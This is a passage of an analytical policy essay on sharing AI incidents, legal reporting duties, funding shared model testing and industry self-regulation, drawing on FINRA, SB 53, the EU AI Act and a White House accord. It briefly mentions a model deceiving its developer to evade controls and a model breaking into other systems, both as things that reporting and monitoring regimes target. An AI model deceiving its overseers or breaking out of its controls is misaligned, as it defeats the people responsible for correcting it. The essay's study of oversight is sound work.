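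Getting firms to share AI incidents is probably harder than getting them to share data about attackers, such as suspicious internet addresses, because an incident report reveals the firm's own mistake and takes people time to write.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after a specific event, usually required by law. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it. The Forum's agreement covers only information sharing, and the Forum stated in slides at a government workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory reporting.

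The three need different rules. Other firms may learn a lot from a near miss that isn't serious enough for a legal report, so the Frontier Model Forum wants firms to discuss such cases in voluntary channels. It also warns that firms will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. For example, if a firm isn't sure whether an incident meets the legal threshold, and describing it to other members would start a legal deadline, the firm's lawyers may tell it to say nothing.

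The Forum's members have an interest in narrow reporting duties because they would have to do the reporting. Its warning is still reasonable, but a badly written exemption could let a firm use a private channel instead of telling the authorities. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by making the duty depend only on what happened, so that a firm would owe the same report whether or not it had told other firms.

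The Forum also allows members to use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards, tests and incident response. This reduces the advantage a rival can gain from a report, although the firm that sent it can't easily tell whether a rival has followed the rule.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers catastrophic harm and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke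 it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Most of the leading American developers, but not Meta, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for the first report. Firms have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, the theft of a model's weights is a serious security breach even if nobody is hurt.

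A firm could therefore have to report a theft to the EU but not to California. Both systems also leave out most near misses, which make up much of what pilots report to NASA. The FAA waives penalties for pilots who report promptly, but neither system does this for firms.

California's SB 53 instead sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, but its confidentiality rules may matter more. Suppose public news of an incident would cost a firm $10 million. If the firm hides the incident, it has a 20% chance of being found out, which would cost it $20 million plus the maximum penalty. Hiding the incident then costs $4.2 million on average, of which the penalty accounts for only $200,000, so the firm would rather hide it than report it publicly. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. If a confidential report has a 10% chance of leaking,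 reporting costs the firm $1 million on average, and the firm does better to report.

### Proposals for a dedicated centre

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to circulate information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader, dedicated systems through which AI labs, other industries and governments can share threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for the paper ranked this idea second in importance among possible priorities, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

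Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations could bring the company business, but information sharing isn't among the examples they give. The ranking shows that a small group of experts wants such a centre, but it leaves open whether firms would use it.

The choice of host will affect whether firms share incidents. The Department of Homeland Security already oversees the automated sharing programme that lost most of its participants. Experience in aviation suggests that the host should be a body that firms trust and that has no power to punish them, and that it should remove names before passing anything on. The centre should also publish how many members contribute, so that heavy reporting by one member can't hide a general decline.

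It could also accept confidential reports from individual engineers, much as NASA does from pilots. Suppose three engineers know about an incident that their employer has decided to hide, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 66%. A firm that expects this has a stronger reason to report first. But it might instead tell fewer of its engineers about incidents, which would make the same failure more likely to happen again.

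## Requiring membership or paying for it

A firm that distrusts a reporting centre can decline to join, just as C can decline to help pay for the $8 million test suite. Governments can respond by making membership compulsory, which removes the participation constraint, or by paying part of the bill, which covers the deficit that truthful and voluntary payments tend to leave.

### What a law or a grant would change

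The table uses the example of the three firms whose net values are each $1 million or $3 million, with equal odds, and whose suite costs $4.5 million. It compares the best voluntary arrangement with a law that makes all three join and with a public grant. The figures are average yearly gains over having no suite, in millions of dollars.

| | Chance of buying the suite | Low-value firm's gain | High-value firm's gain | Public money |
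| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary, no grant | 71% | 0 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Compulsory, no grant | 87.5% | −0.19 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Voluntary, with a grant | 87.5% | 0 | 1.50 | 0.56 |

When no firm can leave, the expected externality mechanism lets the organisers buy the suite whenever it is worth its cost. But a low-value firm then loses at least $190,000 a year. The organisers can't prevent this loss, because a high-value firm would claim to be a low-value one unless it ended up $1.5 million better off than a low-value firm.

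A firm that didn't yet know its own value would still vote for the law, because it would expect to gain $560,000 a year under compulsion, slightly more than the $540,000 under the voluntary arrangement.

The grant leaves no firm worse off, but most of it goes to the firms as information rent. The grant costs the public $560,000 a year and raises the total gain from testing by only $80,000. Taxpayers in effect pay $3.5 million for each extra suite, which is worthwhile only if each one prevents at least that much harm to the public.

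Public money achieves more when the main obstacle is free riding. A, B and C would together pay at most $7.5 million for the $8 million suite, because B and C could read half of the results without paying. A $500,000 grant would cover the shortfall and secure a suite worth $4 million more than it costs.

The government should fix the size of any grant in advance. If it promises to cover any shortfall, firms can agree on reports that make it pay the whole cost. For example, the remainder rule left G, H and J $4 million short of the $12 million they needed. If the government covers the gap and each firm reports a net value of $6 million, any two reports add up to the full cost. No firm then pays, the government owes all $12 million, and no firm would gain by reporting truthfully instead.

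The authority still has to find out what the tests are worth. If it orders the three firms in the table to buy the suite every year, they waste $1.5 million in the one year in eight when all three place a low value on it. Their total gain averages $1.5 million, less than the $1.61 million they get from the best voluntary arrangement. A law that ignores firms' costs can therefore be worse for them than no law, although the public might prefer it because the tests always happen.

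Foreign firms are harder to regulate. A country can set conditions for selling there, but a foreign developer will leave if complying costs it $20 million and its sales in the country earn it $15 million. It may also publish a model that anyone can download while having no local business for a regulator to fine.

### How FINRA charges its members

American brokers have had to join a membership body for decades. The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* bars a registered broker or dealer from trading most securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association or trades only on an exchange where it is a member. A new broker's registration doesn't normally take effect until the broker has joined an association or exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can grant exemptions, but in practice nearly every broker that deals with the public has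 to join FINRA, a registered securities association.

FINRA gets no money from taxpayers. Most of its funding comes from three fees based on a firm's revenue, trading and number of registered staff, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024). The revenue fee is a flat $1,200 for firms with up to $1 million of revenue, with a different rate for each band above that. At the 2026 rates, a firm with $50 million of revenue pays about $143,000 (0.29% of its revenue), and one with $30 billion pays about $21.2 million (0.07%).

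Brokers don't have to tell FINRA what supervision is worth to them or what compliance costs them, so they can't lower their fees by misstating either. A broker could lower its fee by earning less, but one with $1 billion of revenue would save only 55 cents for every $1,000 of revenue it gave up. An AI standards body could similarly base its fees on firms' revenue and the computing power they use for training.

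FINRA still needs to know about members' costs when it decides what to require of them, and firms can exaggerate those costs. The fees also only roughly match the work each firm creates for FINRA, which told the SEC that its members vary too much for it to calculate an exact fee for each.

FINRA doesn't balance its budget exactly every year. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) says that it aims to break even but expects revenue to exceed spending by $165 million in 2026. FINRA adds surpluses to its reserves or returns them to members, as it did with $100 million of fees in March 2026. Because fees depend on things like revenue, no broker can enlarge its refund by misreporting, whereas AI firms could if organisers refunded the pivot mechanism's surplus.

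FINRA also keeps fines out of its operating budget and doesn't set targets for them. Its board can spend the money only on certain purposes, such as technology and training. This reduces any incentive to find members guilty to keep fees down, although members may still benefit from what the fines pay for.

### What a voluntary copy would lack

A voluntary body could charge fees like FINRA's, but it couldn't make firms pay them. Suppose A, B and C split the $8 million bill by revenue, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, or $4 million, $2.4 million and $1.6 million. B would pay at most $1.5 million to join and C at most $1 million, so both would stay out. If they had to join to sell their models, all three would pay, and each would be at least $1 million better off than without the suite.

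But if C had half the revenue, it would owe $4 million for tests with a net value of $3 million to it. A broker in that position has to pay or stop trading, but an AI firm could stay out of the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Meta might stay out. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

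Penalties would be weaker too, because a firm could resign to avoid a fine. A new body would also have no reserves. FINRA aims to keep at least a year's spending in reserve, and that money originally came from selling the Nasdaq stock exchange. Without reserves, a body that lost one large member would have to cut its testing or raise everyone else's fees, which might drive out another.

The Standards Authority's founders plan for it to operate without government oversight, whereas the SEC supervises FINRA. Fortune (2026) points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate authority to self-regulating bodies and oversee them. A body modeled more closely on FINRA would therefore have to answer to the SEC, a financial regulator, unless Congress gave another agency the same power.

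Members would also find it easier to shape the rules. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry, but public governors can develop conflicts of interest of their own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. With only three founding members, each would also know which fee formula suited it best.

### The White House Accord

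The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how much firms will accept when nobody compels them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of controls:

1. It monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
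2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and oversees repairs.

The accord sets no penalties. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

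Each company also arranges its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The companies avoid having to divide a shared bill, but they lose the savings from pooling. Suppose designing a set of tests costs $1.5 million and running it on one firm's models costs $400,000. If six auditors each design their own tests, the total is $11.4 million. A shared design would cut this to $3.9 million and make the results easier to compare.

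Choosing the auditor also gives a firm some control over the result. Suppose a model has a fault that would take $10 million to fix. A strict auditor has an 80% chance of finding it and a lenient one a 30% chance. Hiring the lenient auditor saves the firm an expected $5 million, so that auditor can charge more and still win the contract. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A firm that cares about its reputation may choose the strict auditor anyway, but the accord doesn't require this.

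Even Meta signed the accord, as it had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which also asks for little.

### Gan's model of the accord

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race between AI labs, even if its audits make the labs' AI models safer. Gan models three labs, where a catastrophe at any one ruins them all. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Earlier success is worth more, and a lab that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize.

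A lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces total danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later success, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to win. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at 50%, which gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The first part is three times r because a lab that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own models. The second part reflects the risk of losing the prize to a rival. If a common rule slowed all three labs together, no lab would lose ground, and a month's delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of only 0.25%.

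Racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. They go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

The accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because greater safety makes speed less dangerous for them. With a 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. A single lab slowing down by itself wouldn't help much either. If it cut its research share to the level of the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe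 would still be 57%.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show how strong the real race is. It also leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers during the race. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

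The conclusion about the accord depends less on those numbers than on the assumption that audits can't hold up research. That assumption fits the accord, which doesn't limit speed or let auditors stop a model. But if a lab's board committee blocked releases until the lab had fixed the faults its auditors found, rushing could delay the lab, and the gain from speed would shrink. Gan also doesn't try to measure how well the audits would work.

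Turning the accord's four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still decide how fast to develop AI. A government that wants slower development would have to regulate the pace directly.

### Laws and bills on outside evaluation

No US law yet requires a federal safety test before an AI company releases a model. In June 2026, Newsday reported that Trump had signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees.

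Members of Congress have proposed going further in three main bills, which Hashim and colleagues compared in December 2026. All three, none of which has become law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | How it differs from the others |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
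| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Congress would have to fund a new regulator through taxes or let it charge the firms. Charging them could avoid the conflict of interest seen with credit ratings if the firms couldn't switch to more lenient examiners. FINRA's members, for example, pay for its examiners but can't replace them.

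The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but lets providers do this themselves. Firms that sign the voluntary code of practice must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed, or the firm has searched and can't find a qualified evaluator. The firm chooses the evaluator and pays for the evaluation.

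The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so refusing would probably cost it more than any test.

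Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies allow independent evaluation of their models if they want to operate there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says the government has promised "significant penalties" but hasn't yet said which companies or models the law will cover.

### Public money without compulsion

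Britain has mainly relied on public money. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, received an extra £120 million in October 2026. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, that would pay for about 80 trials like the 2025 biology trial. But much of the money will probably go to staff and computing power.

Free tests would be enough to get firms like B and C to join. If the government paid the whole $8 million for the suite, C would gain $3 million by joining and $2 million by staying out. But a firm that expects a 30-day review to cost it $30 million will still refuse, and compensating it for the delay would cost far more than the tests.

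The money also does not give the AI Security Institute a right to see any model. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by the Institute, says that the Institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers. A bigger budget would not have changed the Institute's legal position when Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release.

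Governments can also free-ride on each other. Suppose a testing programme costs Britain £10 million and brings £4 million of benefit to people in Britain and £36 million to people elsewhere. The programme is worth four times its cost, but Britain would lose £6 million by paying for it alone. Several governments could split the cost, but they would then have the same problem as the firms in getting everyone to join. Britain may be willing to pay more than this calculation suggests because its government also gains expertise from running the tests.

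### The case against compulsion

Large firms may use compulsory rules to keep smaller ones out of the market, whereas a voluntary body can exclude them only from its benefits. Suppose a new test costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 10% for one with $50 million. If the test forces the small developer to close and its customers bring the large one $20 million in profit, the large developer has a financial reason to support the test even if the test finds nothing.

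Regulators can reduce the burden by exempting small firms, but a small developer's model may be as dangerous as a large one's. They could instead base fees on revenue and test every model above a set capability level. FINRA charges its smallest members a revenue fee of $1,200, but medium-sized members pay a larger share of their revenue than the largest do.

Strict rules can also drive out firms that would have made useful products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to several competing businesses. The developer may spend too little on safety because the businesses don't pay it for the full benefit. A compulsory minimum raises safety spending, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, so it can't show whether losing the developer would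 be justified to prevent a catastrophe. Tsoy also notes that weak safety rules backfired in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues.

Rules can also go out of date quickly. Suppose it takes nine units of computing power to build a dangerous model, so a law covers any model that uses at least nine. If the computing power needed for the same abilities falls by two-thirds each year, two years later developers can build an equally dangerous model with one unit, and the law won't cover it. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that new models soon score too high on standard tests for the tests to tell them apart, and that a certificate may no longer be valid once a developer changes its model.

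Lawmakers could let an expert body update the details, as FINRA does for brokers. FINRA's fee changes can take effect as soon as the SEC receives them. But an industry-funded body could use the same speed to weaken its rules, so the public would depend heavily on the agency that supervises it. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that AI companies help fund shared testing tools but pay for none of the work of writing safety standards.

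Hassabis and Amodei disagree about how soon rules for AI firms should become compulsory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary tests. A voluntary period would give the government time to learn which tests work and what they cost. But if firms know that compulsory rules will follow, they have a reason to make testing look expensive during that period. A firm that shows it can test a model for $1 million may soon have to do so every month. The government would therefore learn more if it promised to limit how much testing it could later require, or if it sent its own evaluators to watch the work.
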